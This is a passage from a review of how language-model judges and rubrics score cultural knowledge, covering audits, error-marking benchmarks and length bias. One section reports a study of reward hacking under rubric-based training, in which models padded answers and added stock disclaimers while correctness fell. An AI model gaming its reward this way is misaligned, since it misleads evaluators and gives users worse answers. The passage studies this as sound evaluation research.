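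Qwen3-235B had the highest coherence score and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the lowest. Vo and Koyejo argue that the four dimensions are independent skills. The design can't establish this, because each dimension is scored on a different dataset and task. To separate the effect of the dimension from that of the dataset and task, the judge would have to grade the same explanations on all four dimensions.

Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset twice, once with only a label and once with an explanation. Vo and Koyejo conclude that scoring labels alone systematically overestimates cultural competence, but their F1 scores are mixed.

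They report both micro and macro F1. Micro F1 counts every question equally, so it behaves like overall accuracy. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 65% of the correct labels are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a micro F1 of 0.65. Its F1 is 0.79 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro F1 is 0.39.

On micro F1, the label-only condition usually scored higher, which fits the conclusion. On macro F1, the explanation condition scored higher, averaging 0.74 against 0.67. Vo and Koyejo don't make clear whether the F1 scores in the explanation condition measure the accompanying label or the explanation. If they measure the label, asking for reasons helped the models classify the rarer cases. If they measure the explanation, the explanations passed more often than the bare labels. Either way, the higher macro F1 doesn't show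 that labels overestimate competence.

The explanation scores also varied less between models, which the paper treats as a sign of reliability. Low variation can equally mean that a scorer does not distinguish good models from bad ones, as would happen if it gave every model 0.74.

The four dimension scores are better evidence for the claim. Models that got 75% to 82% of the labels right often left essential parts of the norm out of their explanations. Some of this gap comes from guessing, however. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, accuracies of 75% to 82% fall to 50% to 64% after correcting for guessing, not far above the specificity scores of 0.39 to 0.58. An explanation can also fail because it omits a qualification, even if everything in it is true. The results support the narrower conclusion that a correct label is weak evidence that a model can state the norm behind it.

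To check GPT-5's grading, three trained annotators rated 400 of the responses using the same rubrics. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.81 with the annotators' scores, depending on the dimension. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.65 to 0.79 on a chance-corrected measure. Kappa for whether an answer was correct overall was 0.79 between GPT-5 and the annotators, close to the 0.82 among the annotators.

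The judge and the annotators still disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400 responses (19.5%). Of these disagreements, 38% involved fine distinctions between subgroups, 32% involved conflicts between norms, and 24% involved mistaking length for coherence. Vo and Koyejo then changed how they scored specificity and coherence. If they measured the improvement on the same 400 responses, it may be smaller on new ones.

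### Fluent answers about Igbo culture

Uzor and colleagues got a very different result. They had seven models explain Igbo customs and proverbs, in English and in Igbo. A native-speaking linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash each graded the same 1,238 answers on the four scales from 0 to 2. The kappa in this table is weighted, so a two-point disagreement counts more than a one-point one.

| Quality | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Identical scores | Weighted kappa |
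|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.054 | 0.574 | 59.8% | 0.112 |
| Richness | 0.054 | 0.510 | 59.9% | 0.100 |
| Language quality | 1.494 | 1.580 | 90.9% | 0.833 |
| Fit to the situation | 0.767 | 1.560 | 22.1% | 0.261 |

The judge gave almost the same language scores as the linguist but more than ten times as many points for cultural accuracy. The agreement on language is less impressive than it looks because many answers were easy to grade. Some models broke down when writing Igbo, and one answer repeated a single word 166 times. Both graders automatically gave blank answers 0.

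The linguist's accuracy scores averaged 0.054, which means that at least 94% of the answers got a zero. A program that gave every answer zero would have matched the linguist far more often than Gemini did, since Gemini gave the same score as the linguist on only 59.8% of the answers. That program would have a kappa of 0. Gemini's kappa of 0.112 is only slightly better, so it was poor at picking out the few answers that the linguist thought had any merit.

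The linguist and the judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order for fit, with a rank correlation of 0.883, but the judge's scores were about 0.8 points higher. The judge's average scores for fit and language differed by less than 0.1 for every model. It gave GPT-4o mini a perfect 2.000 on both, while the linguist gave that model 2.000 for language and 1.023 for fit. This pattern would be expected if the judge treated fluent answers as appropriate.

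The rubric's total can cause a similar confusion. The linguist gave GPT-4o mini an average of 3.15 points out of 8, of which 3.02 were for language and fit and 0.12 for accuracy and richness combined. Someone who saw only the total might think the model had some grasp of Igbo culture.

The four scales also seem to have recorded only two separate judgements, one about knowledge and one about language. The linguist's scores for accuracy and richness were identical on every answer, which Uzor and colleagues think makes sense because rich detail built on a false premise has no value. For every model, the linguist's average for fit is within 0.02 of the midpoint between accuracy and language. Reporting the two judgements separately would be clearer than adding up four scores.

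### How large is the gap between choosing and explaining?

Uzor and colleagues asked the same 59 questions in multiple-choice form. Across the three combinations of English and Igbo prompts, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time, but the linguist rated only four of its 177 explanations (2.3%) as fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% of its choices right and 26.0% of its explanations fully correct.

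Guessing can't explain a score of 87%, since a model choosing among four options would still need to know the answer to about 83% of the questions. But the models may have eliminated options without knowing the custom, because many of the wrong ones described Western habits or broad African stereotypes.

A strict rater could account for part of the gap. The guidelines called for the lower score when in doubt, and one person did all the grading, classing 93% of the English answers as primarily fabrications. Another native speaker might have given more of them partial credit. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the judge's leniency from the habits of a single rater.

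Even Gemini, the more lenient judge, gave GPT-4o mini's explanations an average of 0.672 out of 2 for accuracy, or 34% of the available points. The true figure may well be above 2.3%, but both graders' scores are far below the multiple-choice result.

### Inflated scores for swapping names

Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025), in *DIWALI*, found inflated scores on another task. They asked seven small models to adapt American mathematics problems for Indian readers, for example by replacing muffins with parathas, a flatbread. Five people from different parts of India rated 50 adaptations from each model for cultural relevance, from 0 to 5. Two model judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, used a similar scale.

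Both judges gave all seven models higher averages than people did, by 0.50 to 2.46 points. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 1B, which got 0.75 from people and 3.21 from the Mistral judge. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix this, because the Mistral judge's averages ranged only from 3.17 to 3.35, while people's ranged from 0.75 to 2.68. Both judges ranked Mistral 7B's adaptations first, but people ranked them fourth.

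Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the judges gave too much credit for replacing names. In one adaptation, Billy, who sells DVDs on a Tuesday, becomes Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. The name and date are Indian, but selling CDs has no particular connection with the festival.

The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. On both versions of the scale, changing only the names earns a 2, and a text that needs no further adaptation earns a 5, so a text can fit both descriptions. The human raters received examples, including one of a 5 that the judges' instructions didn't include. It changes only the names in a problem about hours of sleep, from Harry and James to Rohan and Vijay. The score is reasonable because nothing else in the problem needs changing. Even with the examples, the raters' average kappa for each model was only 0.21 to 0.59.

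The two judges were also far smaller than the leading models of their time. Their scores are a good reason to check a small judge before using it, but they are little evidence of how a strong one would perform.

### Why two audits reached opposite conclusions

Vo and Koyejo consider a model judge a reliable substitute for people in large evaluations, apart from some cases that need human review. Uzor and colleagues conclude that automated judges fail on cultural accuracy. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

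| | Vo and Koyejo | Uzor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Local knowledge given to the judge | A description of the norm or symbol | Not stated |
| Human graders | Three trained annotators | One native-speaking linguist |
| Language of the answers | English | One third English, two thirds Igbo |
| Main measure of agreement | Correlation | Weighted kappa |

The reference is probably the most important difference. GPT-5 only had to check whether an explanation contained a norm given in its instructions. The three human annotators were given the norm too, and they can't have known most of the customs from experience, because the datasets cover well over 100 countries. Their agreement with GPT-5 shows that both could compare an explanation with a written norm, but not whether local people would accept that norm.

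If Gemini 2.0 Flash had no reference, it was grading many questions that it couldn't answer itself, since the same linguist rated only 26.0% of its own explanations as fully correct. A judge with that accuracy can recognise good grammar, but it is unlikely to detect that a fluent account of a burial rite is invented.

The choice of statistic matters less. Correlation can hide a judge's leniency, but Uzor and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.276 for cultural accuracy. With so few answers scored above zero, any measure of agreement is unstable, and a stricter or more generous linguist could have changed the result considerably.

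The judge's age must also explain some of the difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash is much older than the Gemini 3.7 that Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues tested. Newer models know more, but the five judges that Abdoli and colleagues tested still did worse on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, even when given an expert's criteria.

A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. A second native speaker would regrade a few hundred of the Igbo answers, and a current model would grade them twice, once with the community's verified answer and once without. If the judge's scores dropped close to the speakers' scores only when it had the verified answer, the missing reference would be the main cause. If they stayed high in both conditions, the problem would be how the judge applies the rubric.

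## Marking errors inside long answers

A rubric turns a long answer into a few numbers, which don't show where the answer goes wrong. Two stories about a Bangladeshi wedding might both get 3 out of 5, one because of clumsy grammar and the other because the guests behave as they would at a funeral. An editor could easily fix the first story, but fixing the second takes someone who has been to such a wedding. Even the dimension scores in *CURE* describe an explanation as a whole. To locate the errors, a scorer has to assess smaller units, such as claims, named objects or passages.

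### Checking each claim

*CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) contains 51,700 culturally specific questions in 23 languages. One, in Kirundi, is why the first king of Burundi was called Ntare, meaning lion. Paragraph-length answers to these questions contained more factual errors than answers to questions that mean the same everywhere. To check for factual errors, the study used VeriScore, which splits an answer into small factual claims and looks for evidence for each one.

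*JuICE*, the benchmark of cultural errors in long answers, adapted the method to stories and advice. A language model listed what each sentence assumes about the country. For example, a sentence about a Bangladeshi girl hurrying downstairs to a breakfast of paratha and lentil soup yields three claims: that paratha is a common breakfast there, that lentil soup is too, and that multi-storey houses are common. With another prompt, a model then checked whether Wikipedia articles about the country, or Google results, supported each claim. Any unsupported claim counted as an error.

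The benchmark's 1,050 responses produced 15,134 claims. The table compares the resulting flags with the errors that local people had confirmed.

| Evidence | Claims without support | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 20% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Wikipedia has little information on what people eat for breakfast, so the check against it flagged many sentences that had no errors. Google Search supported far more claims, but the check that used it missed 91% of the errors. The accuracy, precision and recall that *JuICE* reports for a separate sentence-level test imply that about 18% of the sentences contain an error. If that test counts hits in the same way as this one, flagging sentences at random would be about as precise as either check.

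A true claim can also be wrong in context. One response described *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief, as part of mourning the dead. The search results confirmed that *han* refers to collective grief and sorrow, but Korean annotators marked the passage because the feeling is historical and much broader than grief at a funeral. In 2,122 sentences, the search results supported a claim even though annotators had marked the passage around it.

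Claim checking can't find omissions, because a missing fact produces no claim to check. In an earlier version of *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of five languages rated answers from three models. Omissions alone explained 74% of the variance in the ratings, while factual problems alone explained 56%. The two overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Each language had only one annotator and the models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold today. But they suggest that a scorer that checks only stated facts misses much of what readers care about.

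### Comparing the answer with a known norm

CultureBank, a collection of cultural norms from online communities, comes with an entailment test in which a judge decides whether a response implies a documented norm.

*JuICE* includes 210 responses to questions from CultureBank. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied the test to them, passing 98 and failing 112. The failed responses averaged 8.6 confirmed errors, but those that passed still averaged 6.1.

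For a question about Korean desserts, the documented norm was that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. A response stated that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The judge accepted this as implying the norm, but Korean annotators knew of no such desserts. A stricter judge might have failed the response, since ice cream isn't garlic bread. But the test would still cover only one general statement, so a response could pass because of one sentence even if all the others were wrong.

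### Looking up what the answer names

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, measure how closely the things in a text belong to the country it describes. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes about 50 words on a person from a given country, for example reading a favourite book. It does this 500 times for each prompt.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracts the relevant names, such as book titles, and labels each as specific (a dish) or general (a type of ingredient).
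3. A program looks up each name in Wikidata, a public database that gives an item the same identifier in every language. "Lemon" can be a fruit or a film, so the program follows each entry's categories upwards and keeps the one that leads to food.
4. The program reads the item's country of origin from its entry.

Cultural specificity is the share of the named items that come from the right country. In one illustration, German texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Two of the three are American, so the score is 0.67, even though many Americans read *The Hobbit*. A story about a Korean who eats only Korean food and hears only Korean music would get the maximum score of 1, but a Korean reader might find it stereotyped.

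Zhao and colleagues also count how many different items a model names, which reveals repetition that specificity can't detect. In one setting, the model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 attempts.

Depending on the topic, 26% to 36% of the extracted names had no match in Wikidata. Many were books, songs or dishes that the models had made up. The scores use only matched items, so a model isn't penalized for inventing a dish, although naming a real foreign one lowers its specificity.

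The method covers concrete things such as food, clothing and music, and Zhao and colleagues do not intend it for values or moral reasoning. It also does not test how a text uses the things it names. For example, jasmine is easy to look up, but knowing its country of origin does not explain what the smell means to an Indonesian reader.

### Thick description

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the example of a wink to explain this difference. A thin description records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains whether the person was sharing a secret, flirting, making fun of another winker or just practising. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description central to ethnography, arguing that researchers must interpret actions in their social context as well as record them.

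Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, applied the idea to AI-generated images. They held workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts from their own experience, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Participants commented on the images individually, then discussed them as a group. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants judged the images on many grounds besides accuracy, drawing on personal experience, the discussion, and how the wider world talks about their cultures. Qadri and colleagues conclude that thin measures can't capture cultural representation by themselves, but they want to keep using them alongside thicker ones.

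*JuICE* turns this framework into categories for marking errors in text:

| Category | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit language error | Thin | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk |
| Implicit language error | Thick | "Nailed It!" as encouragement for Korean students |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A degree course that the named Indonesian university doesn't offer |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Black garlic in Korean truffles and ice cream |
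| Specificity error | Thick | Saying that Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites |
| Connotation error | Thick | Jasmine as a sign of peace in a Javanese setting, where its sudden smell suggests a spirit |
| Missing context | Thick | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism |
| Logical error | Neither | Taking a "watch sticker" to an exam to keep time |

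The boundaries between error categories aren't sharp. Putting the Bangladeshi character in a coffee shop instead of a tea stall could be incoherence, but it also resembles an example that the benchmark files under missing context, in which a football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda instead of the usual beer. When two people sorted the same errors into categories, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59.

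### How the errors were collected

Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B wrote stories, creative ideas and how-to advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They answered in English for all four countries and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali, for a total of seven settings with 150 responses each. Another model corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes wouldn't obscure the cultural ones.

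The 44 annotators had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two of them read each response independently, highlighted every passage that seemed wrong, explained why and rated how serious it was. Two model judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. Each annotator then checked the passages that the other annotator and the models had marked. An error stayed in the dataset only if every person who checked it agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then tidied the explanations, merged duplicates and assigned the categories, using examples that the researchers had labelled by hand.

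This left 7,470 errors, 40.5% of them thick. In the first stage, people marked an average of 2.3 errors per response, GPT-5.1 marked 3.3 and Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.9. The finished dataset has 7.1 per response, so models apparently suggested most of the confirmed errors.

The annotators approved about 89% of the models' suggestions but only 76% of one another's. This may be partly because the models found more thin errors, which are easier to confirm. Thick errors made up 46.5% of what people found, 39.1% of what Gemini found and 24.0% of what GPT-5.1 found. The annotators may also have accepted some suggestions because the explanation sounded convincing.

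### Deciding when a judge has found an error

A judge and an annotator will seldom highlight exactly the same words. *JuICE* therefore measures their overlap, called intersection over union:

IoU = words in both passages / words in either passage

The judge scores a hit if the IoU is above 0.2. Suppose an annotator marked the nine words "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A judge that marks only "harbinger of peace" has an IoU of 3/9, or 0.33, which is a hit. Marking only "jasmine" gives 1/9, or 0.11, which is a miss. Marking the whole 50-word paragraph that contains the phrase is also a miss, because it gives 9/50, or 0.18.

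The researchers chose 0.2 because it agreed best with a language model that read both explanations and judged whether they described the same problem. The agreement was good but imperfect, with an average F1 of 0.79, so some hits will be the right words flagged for the wrong reason, and some misses will be real errors that were found but marked too narrowly.

### How well the judges did

For the main test, each of ten models read a question and the full response, then looked for errors one paragraph at a time.

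| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

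Even the best judge missed 45% of the confirmed errors, and more than half of its flags matched no confirmed error. The leading models in the table were among the strongest available when the benchmark appeared in May 2026, but developers have released stronger ones since, so the F1 of 0.51 may understate what a judge can do now.

Recall also depended on the kind of error. These are the ranges for the six judges with the highest F1:

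| Category | Recall |
|---|---|
| Explicit language error | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation error | 0.25–0.55 |
| Specificity error | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing context | 0.19–0.31 |

The format may explain part of the low score for missing context. An omission has no location in the text, so an annotator has to attach it to nearby words, and a judge that detects the same gap may attach it to different ones. Asking whether each sentence contains an error doesn't solve this, because an omission may not belong to a single sentence. Recall for missing context in that version of the test was 0.10 to 0.31.

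The sentence test also shows that accuracy can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of the sentences correctly but found only 24% of the faulty ones. About 18% of the sentences contained errors, so a program that called every sentence clean would be right about 82% of the time.

*JuICE* concludes that judges systematically miss thick errors. They also miss many thin ones. Across 14 models, including four built for particular regions, average recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the setting. The gap is wider for the strongest judges, mostly because they find more thin errors.

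The F1 scores can't rank countries by how well models understand them. The same 14 models averaged 0.42 on Bengali responses about Bangladesh and 0.21 on English ones about the United States. The Bengali texts contained many simple mistakes in language, which are easier to find, while about 70% of the errors people found in the American texts were thick.

### What the annotators could and couldn't catch

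Because models helped find the errors, the dataset may favour judges from the same families. Gemini and GPT models take the top three places in the table. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the errors that people had found. Gemini 3 Flash had the best recall, at 0.48, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.46. That drop may be partly due to losing an advantage and partly due to the larger share of thick errors in this subset.

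The highest F1 on the subset was just 0.26, but this figure is hard to interpret, and recall is the safer measure. If the test counts only human-found errors as correct, a judge loses precision whenever it flags a real error that only a model had found.

The full dataset has a milder version of the same problem. It isn't presented as a complete list of errors, so some flags counted as false may be correct. A local rater would have to review those flags to find out how many are.

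Requiring both readers to agree makes the remaining errors more trustworthy, but it also discards every passage on which they disagreed. Those passages may be the ones that interested Qadri and colleagues, who see cultural meaning as something people negotiate and dispute.

The readers, recruited mainly through universities and Prolific, were also a narrow group. Eight of the ten Korean readers were 24 or younger, and none was over 34. In Bangladesh, 13 of the 14 were men. Like *BLEND*'s small panels, these groups may not know some customs. If neither reader knows a custom, an error about it goes unmarked in the dataset, and a judge that correctly flags the error loses precision.

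### Telling the judge what to look for

In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for "cultural or linguistic errors" without explaining what a cultural error is. They then tried adding category definitions, examples of marked paragraphs, or both. With both, Gemma 4 31B's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. F1 rose by 0.01, less than the usual variation between runs.

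The gain in recall was larger for thick errors (6.8 percentage points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). When the faulty examples contained only thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories, perhaps because thin errors then appeared to be the only kind that counted.

Stronger judges showed the same trade-off. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the guided prompts raised recall of thick cultural errors by an average of 12 points but lowered overall precision by four, and F1 fell slightly. If a local editor will review every flag, a few more false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for catching errors like the jasmine one. If the number of flags goes straight into a model's score, the false alarms will make good answers look worse.

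### Training a model to find errors

In *ExCAM* (May 2026), Leiter, Song and colleagues trained models specifically to find cultural errors instead of improving the prompt. *ExCAM* takes an instruction and an answer, then lists each error with its location, type, severity and an explanation. A minor error subtracts one point and a major error subtracts five.

The training and test data came from nine existing datasets, including *BLEND* and *CaLMQA*. Leiter and colleagues treated the original answers as correct, which gave them 18,800 clean examples. They made 12,200 faulty examples from wrong answers, such as choosing Christmas as the most important family holiday in China. A Qwen model produced the remaining 8,300 by inserting errors into correct texts. Three people checked 80 of the English texts with inserted errors, and all three agreed in 94% of cases that the text contained a real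 cultural error.

The trained version of Gemma 3 27B was right about 80% of the time on a test with equal numbers of clean and faulty examples, compared with 66% for the untrained model. To see whether the skill carries over to new material, the researchers held out each of nine datasets in turn and trained on the other eight. The trained models did significantly better than their untrained versions on six of the nine held-out datasets, and better than every untrained model in the comparison on four. They did no better than chance on a dataset about irony.

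*ExCAM* also beat GPT-5 on six of the nine datasets. This comparison is less even because *ExCAM* had trained on other examples from all nine. Each test also had only 100 items. GPT-5 did better on *CaLMQA*, which has the kind of long answers *JuICE* is about. Leiter and colleagues suggest this may be because *CaLMQA* covers many languages.

These results don't yet refute the finding that judges miss thick errors. The 80% measures whether *ExCAM* detects that an answer contains an error somewhere. A typical response in *JuICE* has about seven errors, so "yes" would nearly always be correct, and the hard part is locating them. Most of *ExCAM*'s faulty examples are also wrong answers to questions that have a known right answer. Even when it detected such an error, its explanation gave the exact right answer only 48% of the time.

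The inserted errors may be too easy as well. If a language model can write a cultural mistake on request, a similar model can probably recognise it. The coffee shop and the jasmine, by contrast, appeared unprompted in ordinary stories. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors may not match real ones, and that training can't supply cultural knowledge a model lacks. Running *ExCAM* on the passages in *JuICE* that only people marked would be a much harder test.

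## How length and generic wording raise scores

Many scores tend to improve as answers get longer, because each extra sentence is another chance to match the answer key, resemble the reference or meet a criterion, and many scoring rules don't deduct points for a wrong sentence. A count of errors tends to get worse with length, since a longer answer has more room for cultural mistakes. Generic wording can also earn credit, because an answer can stay on topic and sound considerate without containing anything specific to the place.

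### Lists

Exact match gives a list no credit, while containment match gives it full credit if any item is in the key. Suppose a question asks for a local snack, and each food a model guesses has an independent 20% chance of being in the key. Under containment match, a single guess is marked correct 20% of the time, but a list of five is marked correct 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

| Chance that one item is in the key | 1 item | 3 items | 5 items | 10 items |
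|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

A model that lists five foods with a 20% chance each would therefore outscore a model that names one food and is right 60% of the time. Real lists gain less, because a model usually puts its best guess first. If the chances fall from 20% for the first item to 15%, 10%, 8% and 5%, the list succeeds 47% of the time, still more than double the 20% for the first item alone.

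Token F1 removes most of the advantage of listing several answers. A list of n one-word items that includes a one-word answer from the key scores 2/(n + 1). If each item independently has a 20% chance of matching the key, five-item lists average 0.22, compared with 0.20 for a single guess.

GPT-4's tendency to give long lists when it lacks enough knowledge may have earned it points in this way. In the sample of rejected answers that Myung and colleagues had people examine, partly correct answers and refusals were most common for Azerbaijan, North Korea, Northern Nigeria and Ethiopia. But the sample leaves out lists that included an accepted answer, because those had already received the point, so it can't show how much lists raised GPT-4's score. If models give longer lists for less familiar cultures, containment match adds the most points for those cultures and makes the gap between cultures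 look too small.

### Extra sentences

For a similarity score, the effect of length depends on how the scorer divides the answer. If it turns the whole answer into one vector, extra sentences usually pull that vector away from a short reference. If it scores each sentence separately and keeps the best match, the score after n sentences is

Mₙ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

where sᵢ is the similarity of sentence i to the reference. Adding a sentence can raise this maximum but can never lower it. The Persian scorer that Iranmanesh and colleagues built works this way with pieces of an answer. Suppose that 5% of wrong pieces happen to exceed the cut-off. A wrong answer with ten independent pieces would then pass 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

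BERTScore's recall behaves similarly, but padding normally lowers its precision, so an evaluator who reports only recall leaves out the penalty for padding.

A relevance score like the one in Ragas can be high for the same generic sentence whatever the country. Suppose the answer to a question about school snacks in Ethiopia is "Families in Ethiopia choose school snacks according to tradition, cost and the season". Replacing "Ethiopia" with "Greece" in both the question and the answer should barely change the score.

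### Rubrics that reward coverage

Suppose an extra sentence has a probability q of meeting a criterion worth w points and a probability e of triggering a penalty of p points. On average, adding it changes the score by

qw − ep

Without penalties, another guess can't lower a model's expected score, so the best strategy for a high score is to keep writing. Penalties can make guessing lower the expected score. If naming a common snack adds 5 points and naming a neighbouring group's snack subtracts 4, a guess with a 20% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second loses 0.2 points on average.

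Many rubrics contain few penalties. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. One reason is that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it could mislead.

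A response can earn some of those points with stock phrases. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the rubrics to train a model, its success rate on criteria that require a safety disclaimer rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, a larger increase than in any other category. A cultural rubric might include "acknowledges that customs vary", which the same sentence can satisfy for every country.

Graders can also credit generic answers for criteria they don't meet. The study collected 53,447 cases in which the grader used for training accepted a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 21.1% of these cases, the grader checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. In another 8%, it accepted a related but different concept, like accepting a spring roll for a samosa.

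General scales leave even more to the judge. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), the judge gives one rating from 1 to 10, based on accuracy, comprehensiveness and relevance. Comprehensiveness includes considering "possible nuances or exceptions", and a paragraph about how families differ appears to do this. But relevance requires an answer tailored to the culture "without any generalizations", so the same paragraph should also count against the answer. The prompt doesn't specify which criterion should count more.

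### Evidence that judges prefer longer answers

The best-known attempt to correct for length is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). It builds on AlpacaEval, a general test with 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. The paper showed that the baseline model's own win rate fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

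They corrected the scores by fitting a regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, Δ is its answer's length minus the baseline answer's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the preference. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ, and how it affects this model, ψ. Tanh makes each further increase in length matter less, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. Setting Δ to 0 gives the predicted result for answers of equal length.

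If θ and the difficulty term add up to −0.4, φ is 1.2 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted chance of winning is 63%. Without the length term it is 40%, so the model's apparent advantage comes entirely from length.

In the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.07). Corrected scores could still be manipulated to some extent. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the target length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

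More recent judges differ. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times longer but supposedly no better. The length column below gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. The formatting column gives the same difference for answers with formatting such as headings and lists over plain prose with identical content.

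| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative length scores may well be due to chance. The judges' preference for formatting is clearer, and two human annotators shared little of it, choosing the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. An evaluator who controls for length but not formatting could therefore miss the larger bias. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones need to be tested separately.

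Grading against specific criteria seems to weaken the effect of length on scores but not reliably remove it. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports, the correlation between length and score was about 0.20 to 0.28 for two of the systems. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which grades image descriptions, the correlation was −0.08 for one model and 0.17 for another.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how writing more affects the same model's score, which correlations like these don't show. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 medical questions. Scores on physicians' rubrics rose by an average of 5.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew by about 1,400 characters between the concise and detailed versions,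 which corresponds to about eight points at that rate. Part of the gain may be deserved, since asking for detail also changes what a model includes. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted ten models' scores for length, the ranking stayed the same on one set of questions and changed slightly on the other.

Length can matter more when a model trains on the rubric. In a medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and relevance by 1.10. Length correlated with success on criteria that reward content (0.525), but not with success on criteria about errors and things to avoid (−0.005). These correlations don't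 prove that the rubric caused the decline. Training on rubrics also doesn't always make answers longer; in *Health-SCORE* (2026), it shortened them from an average of 683 tokens to 364.

There is less direct evidence on cultural answers. In Vo and Koyejo's audit of GPT-5's grading, about 19 of the 400 answers (5%) produced strong disagreements that involved confusing length with coherence. But GPT-5 graded coherence on only one dataset, which supplied 100 of the 400 answers. If all 19 were among those 100, the problem affected nearly one in five coherence scores.

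### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers often deserve higher scores. An explanation of what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts should cover the occasion, the people present and the reason, and a six-word answer will leave something out. *ResearchRubrics* attributes the correlation it finds between length and score mainly to this kind of coverage.

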